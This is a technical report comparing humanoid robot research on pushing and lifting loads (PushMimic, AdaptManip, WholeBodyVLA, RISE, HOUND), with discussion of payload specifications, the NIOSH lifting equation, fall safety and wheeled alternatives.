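A robot that stays upright may still push poorly. FALCON's training rewards the robot for following its commands despite a force, but does not specify how far it should lean for a light or a heavy box. The Michigan system PushMimic gives the policy that information during training. The university's researchers released it on 23 November 2026, according to *짐 무거워져도 스스로 자세 바꾸는 '로봇 기술'* (이, 2026).

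Zhuang and colleagues began with one computer-generated human movement, a 3 m push on level ground, and adapted it to the G1. They then needed versions for other loads and slopes. Simply tilting the recorded posture would not work, because it takes no account of the extra force. For each combination of 11 masses from 5 to 15 kg and 16 slopes from 0 to 15 degrees, a program therefore searched for a movement that worked in a physics simulator:

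1. It generates 1,024 random variations of the joint targets.
2. It simulates all of them with the chosen box and slope.
3. It scores each one on how well the box follows its path and how closely the robot resembles the original movement.
4. It generates new variations around the best ones and repeats the process.

The scoring favors leaning the torso further on steeper slopes and lets the feet move back within limits. When the feet stayed in their original places, the robot could not lean enough and the box stalled on steep ramps. The search took about nine minutes per combination, or roughly 26 hours for all 176 run in sequence on one computer.

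The policy receives only the original movement for level ground, however heavy the box or steep the slope. Its reward depends on how closely it matches the version of that movement for the actual box and slope, which it does not receive. It therefore has to infer the right posture from how the robot and box respond. For example, a heavier box moves more slowly under the same push, and a slope changes the direction of gravity relative to the body. PushMimic has no separate load estimator, and its only input from earlier steps is the previous set of joint targets. The difference between these targets and the actual joint angles gives the joint errors.

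For comparison, the team trained an ordinary policy on the same range of masses and slopes but always rewarded it for matching the original posture, rotated to the angle of the ramp. In simulation, the ordinary policy succeeded in 57.8% of pushes and PushMimic in 88.8%, where success required the box to end within 0.1 m of its target. The push force at which half of the attempts failed was 66 N for the ordinary policy and 92 N for PushMimic.

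Both policies trained with the same loads and received the same inputs, so exposure to different loads does not explain the difference between them. As the mass changed, PushMimic reproduced 83% of the change in lean specified by the 176 movements. As the slope changed, it reproduced 99%. The ordinary policy leaned slightly less as the box got heavier, when it should have leaned more. In successful pushes, PushMimic also reduced the heat-producing effort of the arms by 22%, because the leaning torso supplied more of the push.

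This supports the earlier concern about human movement data, which KAIST also used. If the reward requires the robot to match one recorded posture, varying the load in simulation may not produce the right adjustments.

In the treadmill tests, the real G1 leaned further within one stride, about 1.5 seconds, each time someone added weight to the box. Over nine runs, it pushed for a total of 8.5 minutes and covered 307 m of belt without falling. At 19 kg, the box was heavier than any in training. With the friction used in simulation, pushing it up the 10-degree slope would have taken about 124 N, above the 92 N at which half of the simulated pushes failed. However, the belt may have been more slippery than the simulated ramp, and staying upright on a treadmill is an easier standard than placing a box within 0.1 m.

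The team replaced the robot's hands with hinged flat plates, which stay flush against the box as the torso leans. Cameras in the room measured the box's position, and Zhuang and colleagues name this dependence as the main obstacle to using the system on a real loading ramp.

### How the tests compare

The results below are all from physical robots:

| Method | Robot | Heaviest load | Reported result | Help from outside the robot |
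| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LALO, Fu and colleagues | Tiangong 2.0 Pro | 5 kg carried | No success rate | None described for finding the box |
| SplitAdapter, Kang and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 6 kg carried | 8 of 9 attempts at 6 kg | Room cameras track robot and box |
| Three policies, Xiao and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 4 kg carried, 112.8 kg on a cart | No success rate | Speed and force commands |
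| VOFA, Hu and colleagues | Booster T1 | 17 kg pushed | Above 80% over all real tests | Room cameras locate the target |
| PushMimic, Zhuang and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 19 kg pushed up a 10-degree slope | 9 runs without a fall, at various loads and slopes | Room cameras track robot and box |
| *HEFT* | L7 | 24 kg carried | No success rate | A person directs the movements |

The G1's weak arms partly explain why the carrying figures are lower than the pushing figures. A controller can't compensate for weak arms, however well it estimates the mass. LALO's 5 kg is harder to explain this way, since Tiangong is about as heavy as the KAIST humanoid was at the audit, but the task scene may have called for 5 kg boxes.

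v0.9's reported 20 kg lift exceeds every carried load in the table except the L7's. It also has the advantage of working without room cameras, which the SplitAdapter and PushMimic tests used. But those two teams varied the load systematically, and PushMimic's did so during the push. Kang and colleagues kept the box's dimensions the same at every mass, so its size gave no clue to its mass. No published account describes a similar test of v0.9. The robot may adapt to whatever it picks up, or the team may have trained it for loads close to the 20 kg in the video.

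## Working without an operator in a changing environment

A controller that keeps a robot upright under an unknown load doesn't select which object to pick up or where to take it. In many robot videos, a person makes those decisions off camera. Saying that a robot works "on its own" or "in a dynamic environment" can therefore mean several things, and the published evidence on v0.9 supports some of them much better than others.

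### What "on its own" can mean

| Meaning | What a person may still do | Evidence for KAIST's humanoids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No physical support | Everything except hold the robot up | Good for v0.7, not stated for v0.9 |
| A person starts or steers each motion | Choose the motion or walking direction while the policy moves the joints | Fits everything published about v0.9 |
| No teleoperation (control by a person at a distance) | Set the task before the robot starts | Not confirmed |
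| The robot finds the object, chooses what to do and recovers from errors | State the goal | Only the onboard cameras point this way |

James-Rodil reports that in its spring field test, the KAIST humanoid sprinted across a football pitch and changed direction after kicking a ball, which would be hard to do while hanging from a support frame.

The cameras on v0.9's body don't rule out teleoperation, because a remote operator can look through them too. *WholeBodyVLA* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues) describes recording training runs in roughly this way, with a person using a virtual-reality headset to move a robot's arms and a joystick to make it walk.

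### What "dynamic environment" can mean

A dynamic environment is one that changes while the robot works. Engineers use the word differently for movement, which they call dynamic when momentum matters, as it does when a robot walks carrying 20 kg.

| What changes | Evidence from KAIST |
| --- | --- |
| Objects move | v0.9 moved objects itself, but no account describes anyone moving one during its task |
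| The load changes | v0.9 handled different loads, but no account describes a change partway through a task |
| The ground is uneven | The 2025 platform crossed obstacles and stairs |
| Something pushes the robot | A humanoid from Park's laboratory withstood a light push at the National Assembly |
| People are nearby | No published test of avoiding them |

112.ua reports that the 2025 robot crossed obstacles, stairs and debris without cameras, using only its internal sensors. UNN's *KAIST humanoid robot recreates Jackson's moonwalk and runs at 12 km/h. Video* also mentions stairs. Walking without cameras is useful for carrying, because a large box blocks the robot's view of the floor in front of its feet. But neither report describes the robot crossing debris with a load.

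The v0.9 material therefore supports, at most, the claim that the robot can move objects that push back on it and that its controller copes with the resulting forces. It is not known whether the robot would notice that someone had moved a box, or stop for a person who walked in front of it.

### From camera image to release

An autonomous lift is a chain of steps, each of which can fail in its own way:

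1. **Find the object in the image.** Clutter, poor light or a similar object nearby can make the robot choose the wrong thing. Many laboratories stick a printed marker on the object to avoid this problem.
2. **Calculate its position.** The sideways offset equals the distance times the number of pixels from the image centre, divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. An object 1.5 m away and 120 pixels off centre is 0.30 m to the side if the focal length is 600 pixels. The robot then converts this position from the camera's viewpoint to its body's. If it misjudges the camera's tilt by 2 degrees, an object 1 m away appears 3.5 cm from its true position.
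3. **Approach.** The robot has to stop where both arms can reach. If it is 0.5 m from the box and its heading is wrong by 5 degrees, the box is about 4 cm off to one side.
4. **Grasp.** One hand may touch first and push the box away or turn it.
5. **Lift.** The box may slip or tilt as its weight comes onto the hands.
6. **Carry.** The arms and the box itself often hide the object from the camera, so the robot may not notice that its grip is slipping.
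7. **Release.** The box may catch on a hand or land too close to an edge. A robot leaning back to balance a heavy load also has to straighten up as the shelf takes the weight.

Heavier boxes are much harder to hold if the robot only presses its palms against the sides. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each palm must press with 196 N to hold a 20 kg box, and with 236 N while accelerating it upwards at 2 m/s². A 2 kg box needs a tenth of these forces. The robot can avoid most of this squeezing by supporting the box from below with its hands or forearms, but it first has to get them underneath.

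Small failure rates also compound. If each of the seven steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the task would succeed only 70% of the time. If the robot could notice each failure and retry once with the same odds, the task's success rate would rise to 98%. Recovering from failures can therefore matter more than making any single step slightly more reliable.

### AdaptManip: keeping track of a box it can't see

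Byrd and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built AdaptManip around this kind of recovery. Their robot, a Unitree G1, first walks to a given spot in front of a box. The box starts outside the camera's view, so the robot uses lidar to track its own position on the way. It switches to grasping and lifting when it is within 0.5 m of the box, then carries the box to a target location.

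One policy handles walking. A second policy, trained later and without recordings of people, sends the walking policy commands for speed, turning and body height, and adds corrections to 17 joints in the waist and arms. Training rewards pressing on the box with both hands and moving along with it, and penalises letting the hands slide.

It also needs to know where the box is. A marker on top of the box gives its position and orientation when the camera can see it. The rest of the time, the robot relies on a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each step to the next. The network's inputs are:

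- the latest camera measurement, or zeros if there is none
- the robot's proprioception
- the action the robot has just carried out

If both hands are gripping the box and rise 10 cm, the box has presumably risen 10 cm too. The network learns relationships like this by comparing its estimates with the true positions in the simulator.

The policy and the estimator train together. At first the estimates are too poor to be useful, so the policy receives a mixture:

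position supplied = w × estimated position + (1 − w) × true position

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the policy must gradually learn to handle the estimator's errors. Instead of using camera images, the simulator adds noise to the box's true position and hides that position at random, to imitate a camera that loses sight of the box.

Byrd and colleagues tested the system in the simulator they had used for training and in a second one that the policy had never encountered. Each result covers 135 attempts, with boxes of three masses, three sizes and three levels of friction:

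| Version | Success, training simulator | Success, second simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdaptManip | 85% | 75% |
| Without the estimator | 62% | 37% |
| Without the estimator, but with hand positions | 88% | 61% |
| Learns directly from camera images | 63% | 37% |
| Follows one fixed grasping motion | 42% | 0% |
| Receives the box's exact position | 91% | 79% |

Knowing the position of the hands is nearly enough while they hold the box. The box slipped more often in the second simulator, and the slips couldn't be detected from hand positions alone.

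The result for the fixed motion is weak evidence against KAIST's use of human movement data. A policy that has to follow a single grasp is easy to outperform, and PushMimic showed that a recorded movement can work well when its developers adapt it to different loads.

Better vision would not fix most of the remaining failures. In the second simulator, AdaptManip reached the box in 90% of attempts, lifted it in 88% and finished the task in 75%. The version given the box's exact position lifted it in 97% but finished the task in only 79%, so carrying was still the weak step.

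AdaptManip also averaged 1.9 drops and 6.3 regrasps per attempt there. Byrd and colleagues fairly take the regrasps as a sign of active recovery, but the regrasps also mean that the robot kept losing its grip. Training attempts ended when the box fell below 0.25 m, so the policy presumably learned to recover a box from a table but not from the floor. Dropping a 20 kg load even once could damage the goods or injure someone.

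The real G1 ran the whole sequence using only onboard sensors. In one run the grip loosened briefly, and the robot corrected it with a small arm movement. The estimator kept tracking the box after the camera lost sight of it. The 85% and 75% success rates apply only to simulation, and Byrd and colleagues give none for the hardware.

AdaptManip comes close to working "on its own" in the strictest sense, because nobody steers the robot and it can recover from some errors. But the robot doesn't choose its task, and it needs the marker and has to be told where to stop. The boxes were also light, and in training the heaviest was only about 2.4 kg heavier than the lightest.

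### WholeBodyVLA: learning from video and robot data

WholeBodyVLA takes nearly the opposite approach. It learns from examples and never calculates an explicit position for the object. It is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

The main obstacle for such models is data, since recording a humanoid under teleoperation is slow and expensive. Jiang and colleagues therefore used about 300 hours of video from people who wore head cameras as they walked, turned and squatted near objects. Such video contains no joint angles or motor commands, so the training extracts a substitute:

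1. A network compares two frames a short time apart and compresses the change into a code. A second network must be able to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code, so the code has to capture the movement.
2. The large model learns to predict these codes from an image and an instruction.
3. A smaller network learns from teleoperated runs, 50 for each task, to convert the codes into arm positions and walking commands.

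The team trained separate code networks for walking and handling. In a walking video the whole view shifts, while in a handling video mostly the arms move. A single network tended to confuse the two. The handling examples came from AgiBot World, a large collection of recordings from real robots.

The walking commands are unusually simple. The model chooses −1, 0 or 1 for each of forward, sideways and turning movement, and sets a body height. A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, turns these commands into leg movements. Jiang and colleagues argue that controllers trained to follow a continuous range of speeds are poor at stopping precisely, which a robot has to do before it grasps something.

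They tested the system on an AgiBot X2 humanoid, with 25 attempts per task. Judges who didn't know which system was running decided whether each half of a task had succeeded. The counts below are for complete tasks:

| Task | WholeBodyVLA | Person steers the walking | OpenVLA-OFT | GR00T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a bag, step sideways, squat and put it in a carton | 13 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
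| Squat, lift a box, turn and put it on a cart | 17 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Grip and push a 50 kg cart | 22 | 22 | 14 | 11 |
| All tasks, out of 75 | 52 | 43 | 32 | 25 |
| Published average, counting half-tasks | 78.0% | 64.0% | 56.7% | 42.0% |

In this test, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T, two other vision-language-action models, used WholeBodyVLA's leg policy. WholeBodyVLA completed 69% of the tasks. The published 78% includes credit for half-finished tasks.

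In the second column, a person steered the robot into place and WholeBodyVLA then handled the object. Almost all of WholeBodyVLA's lead over this setup came from the box task, where the robot grasped the box in 19 attempts when it walked there on its own and in 9 when a person steered it. The person had not seen the training runs and probably stopped the robot in places where the model had not learned to grasp from. This is a good case for learning the approach and the grasp together.

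The simple commands also helped. With a conventional speed-following controller, the average fell to 54%, and the robot completed the bag task once in 25 attempts. Without the codes learned from video and robot recordings, the average was 39%.

WholeBodyVLA is more flexible than AdaptManip because it needs no marker and takes instructions in words. It is less self-contained because its large model ran on a separate workstation and sent commands about 10 times a second. Jiang and colleagues list cluttered and dynamic environments among the remaining problems.

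### RISE: joining skills that people recorded separately

A long teleoperated recording is useless if the robot falls near the end. Short recordings of walking or grasping are easier to make, but they leave out the transition between the two.

Engineers at Seoul National University, with a co-author at Nvidia, address this gap with RISE. Kee, Oh and colleagues describe it in *Learning Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Responsibility-Induced Specialized Experts for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The university laboratory responsible, RLLAB (2026), announced in June that the robotics conference IROS 2026 had accepted the paper.

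RISE replaces the part of GR00T that produces actions with two "experts", networks that each propose an action. During training, the expert that better predicts the recorded action gets a larger share of the update. With two experts, the rule works out as

share of expert 1 = ½ × (1 + (error of expert 2 − error of expert 1) / β)

with the result limited to between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5 and the errors are 0.2 and 0.4, the first expert gets 70% of the update and the second 30%. The better expert at walking therefore gets most of the walking practice and improves further. Both experts are bad at the start, so an initial phase assigns the examples according to whether the arms or the legs are moving more.

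Another network learns to predict these shares from the camera image and the instruction, and uses them to mix the two proposals. When the robot finishes walking and nearly stops, the predicted shares shift from clearly "walking" towards an even mix. This shift triggers the next instruction in a fixed list.

This rule doesn't check whether the step worked. If the robot misses a can and then pauses, it may move on to the carrying step without the can. RISE can sequence a task without an operator, but it has no explicit way to go back and repeat a step.

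In simulation, RISE completed 87.3% of tasks on average, compared with 73.6% for the original GR00T. On a real G1 handling cans and cups, RISE averaged 50% and GR00T 30%. A person told GR00T when to start each step, so RISE did better with less help. The results for individual tasks are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts each, too few for any single result to be very reliable. The gap was largest in the five-step tasks, where RISE succeeded in 40% of attempts and GR00T in 5%.

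The real robot failed most often when it had to walk to an object before grasping it, but was fairly reliable when grasping came first. Small errors in distance or heading put the robot in positions the recordings had not covered. The same weakness appeared when a person steered the AgiBot.

Kee and colleagues designed RISE for walking and handling objects one at a time, and they describe doing both at once as an open problem. v0.9 does both at once when it pushes an object, so RISE would help it more with deciding what to do next than with the push itself.

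### How HOUND chose its gait

The closest published work from Park's laboratory on choosing between skills is the July paper on HOUND, which involves no objects. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained the robot to choose between a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together, and a bound, in which the front legs move as a pair and then the hind legs do.

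The policy selects a gait based on the terrain ahead, the state of the robot's body and the commanded speed. At 2 m/s, HOUND trotted over a 17.5 cm obstacle but bounded over a 44 cm one. On the same terrain, it trotted at 1 m/s and bounded above 4 m/s. With all sensing and computing on board, it covered 1.1 km of a campus with stairs and ramps, and 340 m of forest with fallen trees and slippery leaves.

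In simulation, the team compared this policy with versions limited to one gait, on seven kinds of terrain and at several speeds. Being able to choose a gait mainly kept the robot from doing very badly on some terrain or at some speeds. The policy that could choose had the best score in only 44% of the comparisons, but it was usually close in the rest. On average it was 5% behind the best score, compared with 13% for bounding only and 25% for trotting only.

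HOUND's torque comes from a network trained on calculated movements, which supplies the familiar part of a gait, and from the policy, which adds a correction. The calculated movements did not include jumping over a log, and when HOUND did this, the correction grew as the jump began. The correction also grew when one of the robot's legs broke during a walk, and HOUND kept its balance.

A humanoid that handles objects could use one policy to choose between lifting with a squat, lifting with a stoop and pushing, much as HOUND's policy chooses between gaits. The policy could also add corrections for an unfamiliar load. The method for training HOUND's vision should transfer as well. A "teacher" network first learns from an exact map of the terrain, and a "student" network then learns to produce the same output from a depth camera and lidar. For the humanoid, the teacher could learn from the exact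 position of a box instead of a terrain map.

Impacts above 10 g made HOUND's lidar unreliable and sometimes shut it down, until Kang and colleagues added a 3D-printed vibration absorber. A humanoid that steps heavily while carrying 20 kg may need similar protection for its sensors.

Other parts of HOUND's approach don't transfer to the humanoid. The ground mostly stays where it is when HOUND steps on it, so an image from half a second ago is still useful, but a box moves when the robot touches it. HOUND's view of the terrain also stays fairly clear, whereas a humanoid's load can hide both the object and the floor.

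HOUND also chose between only two gaits, while following a given speed and moving mainly forwards. A robot tidying a workshop would have to choose among many objects and places to put them, and judge whether a grasp had worked before walking away. KAIST has not published a system that does this for v0.9 or its earlier robots.

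## How the load figures compare with other robots and with factory work

v0.9 can lift 20 kg, which is close to the loads that makers quote for humanoids they want to sell to factories. But each maker decides how long the robot holds the load, how far from its body, and in what posture, so robots with similar figures can be quite different.

### Why payload figures are hard to compare

Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), the specification sheet for the company's 90 kg Atlas, lists weight capacities of 50 kg "instant", 30 kg "sustained" and 20 kg with one hand. These are 56%, 33% and 22% of the robot's own mass. The sustained figure is presumably lower than the instant one because the motors heat up, but the sheet does not define how long "sustained" is. KAIST has published only one lifting figure for v0.9, and it is unclear whether that figure is closer to Atlas's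 instant or sustained capacity.

The load's distance from the shoulders matters as much as time. In the earlier estimate, the two shoulders together needed 69 N·m to hold 20 kg at 0.35 m. The same torque holds 28 kg at 0.25 m but only 14 kg at 0.50 m. A maker could honestly publish any of these figures for the same robot.

A robot can carry more if its body takes part of the weight, as Atlas's did with the refrigerator. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi explain in *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work* that the robot learned to adapt to the way the refrigerator settled between its torso, arms and hands. They trained the policy on loads of 23 to 32 kg, and it moved a refrigerator of more than 45 kg whose contents shifted. This is good evidence that the controller can handle unfamiliar loads, although the engineers give no success rate. It is weaker evidence of what the arms can do alone,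 and a robot placing a part inside a machine usually can't hold the part against its body.

Walking with a load is also harder than standing with it. v0.9 and Atlas both walked with their loads, so their demonstrations are easier to compare with each other than with a standing robot's figure.

Specifications can be much less reliable than demonstrations. The US company Foundation Future Industries presented its Phantom MKII on 18 November 2026. *자기 몸무게만큼 짐 운반…90kg '괴력 휴머노이드'* (이, 2026) reports that the robot weighs 88 kg and can carry up to 90 kg. Foundation's website lists the payload of the previous Phantom, which weighs 80 kg, as 40 kg in one place and 20 kg in another. Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025) gives 20 kg as the maximum. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the first model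 could not carry heavy loads at all in field trials.

The new 90 kg figure may still be correct, but the robot probably couldn't hold that much out in front. Held 0.35 m in front, the load would move the combined centre of mass forward by 18 cm, well past the toes of a 24 cm foot, and the shoulders would need to produce about 309 N·m of torque. Carrying the load on the back or shoulders would be much easier. Neither 이 nor InternetUA describes how the robot holds it.

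At a competition, people other than the maker can at least watch the lift. TechNode's *Chinese humanoid robot team wins first weightlifting title after lifting 16kg* (2026) reports that a robot from a joint team of Beijing Humanoid and HUST (Huazhong University of Science and Technology) won the first humanoid weightlifting title in August 2026, starting with 15 kg and working up to 16 kg. TechNode doesn't describe the style of lift, and raising a weight overhead would be much harder than picking up a box, so v0.9's higher figure of 20 kg doesn't prove that it is stronger.

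### The published figures

The other main comparison is Digit 5, a humanoid from the US company Agility Robotics. It weighs about 128 kg and can repeatedly lift up to 23 kg, according to 이 (2026) in *하루 20시간·23kg 짐 계속 나르는 휴머노이드 로봇*.

| Robot | Its mass | Load | Load as a share of its mass | Type of evidence | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KAIST humanoid at the parliamentary audit held at KAIST, October 2026 | 72.5 kg | 20 kg | 28% | Stated specification | 박 |
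| Digit 5 | 128 kg | 23 kg, repeatedly | 18% | Specification in a press report | 이 |
| Phantom MKII | 88 kg | 90 kg | 102% | Specification in a press report, before production | 이 |
| Atlas with a refrigerator | 90 kg | 23 kg | 26% | Video | The Asia Business Daily |
| Atlas with a heavier refrigerator | 90 kg | More than 45 kg | More than 50% | Maker's written account | Rodriguez and colleagues |
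| Atlas, sustained | 90 kg | 30 kg | 33% | Maker's specification | Boston Dynamics |
| Weightlifting winner | Not given | 16 kg | Unknown | Competition result | TechNode |

The 28% figure is for the robot that appeared at KAIST during the National Assembly committee's October audit, so it applies to v0.9 only if that was the same robot.

On that basis, KAIST's robot is about level with Atlas in the refrigerator video. But Atlas has since handled much heavier loads, and the v0.9 video doesn't indicate whether KAIST's robot could too.

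Digit 5 has the lowest ratio in the table, but its figure is the only one that explicitly covers repeated lifting. Its mass also helps it balance. Holding 23 kg at 0.35 m moves Digit 5's combined centre of mass forward by 5.3 cm, compared with 7.6 cm for a 72.5 kg robot holding 20 kg. A high ratio indicates light, powerful construction, which isn't necessarily what a factory needs most.

Load-to-weight ratios are even less useful for comparing robots of very different sizes. *두 팔로 500kg 든다…4m 초대형 휴머노이드 로봇* (이, 2026) describes Neo1, a mostly hydraulic Chinese robot that weighs about 1.2 tonnes and handles up to 500 kg with two arms. That is 42% of its mass, a higher ratio than KAIST's robot achieves, but Neo1 is 4 m tall and could not work at an ordinary bench.

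None of these sources gives a pushing figure to compare with v0.9's 35 kg. A comparison would mean little anyway without data on the object's friction or rolling resistance.

### Park's target of 25 kg

Park is developing his humanoid for factories, with a target payload of at least 25 kg, according to Popular Science. The reported 20 kg lift is four-fifths of that minimum.

He chose the target because of South Korea's labour shortage, which a robot that can carry only light objects would do little to relieve. The country has one of the world's largest manufacturing sectors, but its workforce is ageing and few young people want welding or assembly-line jobs. Older skilled workers and foreign workers fill some of the gaps, but there are too few of both.

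The remaining 5 kg would make the load harder to hold and to balance. Ignoring the weight of the arms, holding 25 kg at 0.35 m takes 86 N·m from the shoulders, compared with 69 N·m for 20 kg, and produces 56% more heat for 25% more weight. The heavier load also moves the combined centre of mass forward by 9 cm instead of 7.6 cm, so the assumed 72.5 kg robot could brake at only about 0.3 m/s² without stepping, compared with 0.5 m/s² at 20 kg.

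Popular Science adds that most humanoids on the market carry far less than 25 kg. That is becoming less true of industrial models, because Atlas's sustained capacity is already above the target and Digit 5's is just below it.

The weights that factories can safely ask people to lift are a better guide to the right payload than the labour shortage is. The shortage is a good reason to build a factory robot, but not a reason to choose a payload of 25 kg over 15 or 40. Welding and assembly, for instance, depend at least as much on skill with tools as on lifting capacity.

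### What the 23 kg limit for people means

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) has an equation for the heaviest load that nearly all healthy workers could lift during a shift without a higher risk of back pain:

recommended limit = 23 kg × H × V × D × A × F × C

The 23 kg is called the load constant. Each of the other factors is at most 1, so it can only lower the limit:

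- H is for the distance between the hands and the ankles. It is 25 divided by the horizontal distance in centimetres.
- V is for the starting height of the hands. It falls by 0.003 for each centimetre above or below 75 cm.
- D is for the vertical distance the load travels. It is 0.82 + 4.5 divided by that distance in centimetres.
- A is for twisting, and falls by 0.0032 for each degree.
- F is for how often and for how long the person lifts. It is 0.75 for one lift a minute over an eight-hour shift.
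- C is for the grip, and ranges from 0.9 to 1.

The limit therefore reaches 23 kg only for an occasional short lift at about waist height, close to the body, with a good grip and no twisting.

Suppose a worker lifts a box with good handles once a minute for eight hours. The box is 35 cm in front of the ankles, starts at a height of 75 cm and goes up by 50 cm. The limit is then

23 × 0.71 × 1 × 0.91 × 1 × 0.75 × 1 = 11 kg.

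If the same lift starts 25 cm above the floor, the limit drops to 9.5 kg.

The 23 kg load constant is meant to protect people's backs, and many people can lift far more than that once. v0.9's 20 kg lift therefore doesn't show that it is nearly as strong as a person. A robot's limits come from torque, heat and balance rather than the risk of back injury.

The equation suggests that 20 kg would be enough for a lot of factory work. In a factory that follows it, the boxes in the example would weigh no more than 11 kg, just over half what v0.9 lifted. For such jobs, the robot's reliability is probably a bigger obstacle than its strength. Extra strength matters more for loads that now require two people or a hoist, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe their refrigerator lift as a benchmark for awkward two-person lifts.

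Park's target of 25 kg would cover loads up to the NIOSH load constant of 23 kg, with a small margin. US makers seem to aim for about the same weight. Digit 5's repeated lift, the refrigerator in Atlas's video and the boxes that Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads from trucks are all 23 kg. The makers may have chosen this weight because of the NIOSH constant, or because it is about 50 pounds, a round number in the United States.

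The equation covers only lifting and lowering with two hands. It doesn't apply to carrying, or to pushes like v0.9's 35 kg.

### From one lift to a full shift

A robot that lifts one box a minute would make 480 lifts in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeded 99% of the time, it would fail about five times per shift, and someone would have to pick up the box or restart the robot each time. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every two shifts. SplitAdapter succeeded in 8 of 9 attempts with a 6 kg box, and at that rate the robot would fail about 53 times per shift.

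To be 95% confident that a robot fails on fewer than 1% of lifts, a team needs about 300 successful lifts in a row. Even a long, uncut video would rarely show that many.

The robot also has to keep up with the production line. If the line needs one box a minute and the robot walks 10 m each way at 1 m/s, it has 40 seconds to find the box, grasp it, lift it and put it down. A robot that regrasps several times, as AdaptManip's did in simulation, may finish the task too late. If each box takes two minutes, the factory needs two robots to do the same job.

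Heavy work also drains the battery faster. Boston Dynamics lists four hours of battery life for Atlas but two with heavy lifting, so heavy lifting roughly doubles the average power consumption. Atlas changes its own battery in three minutes, and a battery charges in 1.5 hours, so two batteries are enough for almost continuous heavy work.

Agility instead relies on fast charging. Digit 5 runs for up to 90 minutes and charges in nine minutes, and the company expects it to work more than 20 hours a day. It could work nearly 22 hours if it lost no time getting to the charger. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) presents the 20 hours as a goal. Early access starts in the first half of 2027, and the full release is planned for the second half. Customers have used earlier versions of Digit for three years, which gives Agility experience to build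 on.

How much a robot's motors heat up depends on how much of each cycle it spends holding a load. The shoulder of an arm like KAIST's RAIPAL needs 51 N·m when the arm holds half of a 20 kg load and 17 N·m when it holds nothing. If the arm holds the load for 20 seconds of every minute, the shoulder motor heats up about as much as it would under a steady 33 N·m, roughly half the torque the joint can sustain. The arm could therefore be adequate for moving boxes between two nearby tables but marginal for carrying them across a hall.

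KAIST has not published v0.9's battery life, cycle time, success rate or motor temperatures. The video comes too early in development to expect all of them, but a factory would need them before it could use the 20 kg figure for planning.

### When a loaded robot falls

A 72.5 kg robot carrying a 20 kg load, both with their centres of mass 0.9 m above the floor, can release about 800 J in a fall, roughly as much as dropping the load alone from 4 m. Digit 5 carrying 23 kg would release about 1,300 J from the same 0.9 m, so the extra mass that helps it balance also makes a fall more dangerous. If a 1.8 m robot tips over like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, and anything in its outstretched arms lands even further away.

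Cutting the power makes most industrial machines safe, but it makes a standing humanoid collapse. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes an alternative called a category 1 stop. When someone presses Digit's emergency stop, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling over. This works only if the control system is still functioning, so it helps less when a fault in that system is the reason for stopping.

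Digit's safety features have developed gradually. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop, and the company learned what industrial sites require from early deployments, including one at Amazon in 2023. Digit 5 can detect a nearby worker and steer away, stop or crouch, according to 이's report on the robot. Crouching reduces the energy of a fall, but a robot holding a large box may not have room to do so.

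Arms can also soften a fall. New Equipment Digest's *Digit* describes an earlier version of the robot that used its arms to slow its fall. A robot holding a 20 kg box can't do this unless it drops the box, which may hit someone. If it can't get up after a fall, a person has to lift it. InternetUA reports that the ability to get up emerged as a requirement for work in the field during trials of the first Phantom in Ukraine.

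Established safety standards for industrial robots were poorly suited to machines that need power to stay upright. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) therefore began work on ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that rely on active balance, including two-legged ones. It was a working draft in 2025. ISO projects commonly take about three years, so it is probably still unfinished, and makers can't yet certify a humanoid against it.

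In the meantime, makers have to rely on other assessments. Agility told the press that Digit 5 was the first humanoid to pass an independent field evaluation based on US Occupational Safety and Health Administration workplace safety standards. That is useful evidence, but it does not replace a common test of how loaded humanoids fall. The light push during the October audit at KAIST was a much milder test.

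### Wheels or legs

Wheels would eliminate many of these problems. In October 2026, the Korean news site iNews24 reported on Billy, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base from the Korean company Neubility. According to the report, wheels are faster and more stable than legs on the flat floors of factories and warehouses, and they reduce the risk of falling, power consumption and building costs.

The physics supports this, especially for heavy loads. If the wheels are 70 cm apart front to back, the centre of mass can move 35 cm in either direction before the robot tips, compared with 12 cm for the assumed humanoid. A 20 kg load at 0.35 m uses less than a quarter of that margin. The wheeled robot could also push the 35 kg crate from the earlier example without leaning, because the 19 cm shift would stay within its base. It needs no knee torque to stand still, and it doesn't fall over if it loses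 power.

Park accepts part of this argument. He told Popular Science that wheels can be an efficient way to move fast, and that a robot should suit its task and surroundings. His team's example is MARVEL, a four-legged robot with magnetic feet that climbs steel structures in places like shipyards. By the same principle, wheels would suit a robot that works on flat floors.

The usual reply is that factories were built for people. Boston Dynamics says Atlas can use the same workstations and equipment as human staff, and New Equipment Digest says Digit works in existing spaces without costly alterations. A wheeled robot would need a ramp or lift wherever people use stairs.

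However, much of this reply is an argument for arms rather than legs. Shelves, tools and door handles require hands at human height, which Billy also has, on a torso that rotates fully and moves up and down. Legs are necessary only for stairs, high thresholds, ladders and floors with obstacles. Even in buildings with stairs, people usually move heavy goods by trolley, forklift or lift, so the stairs argument is weaker for a robot that mainly carries 20 kg boxes than for one that inspects equipment on several floors. The argument is stronger on ships and building sites, where the floor may change from week to week.

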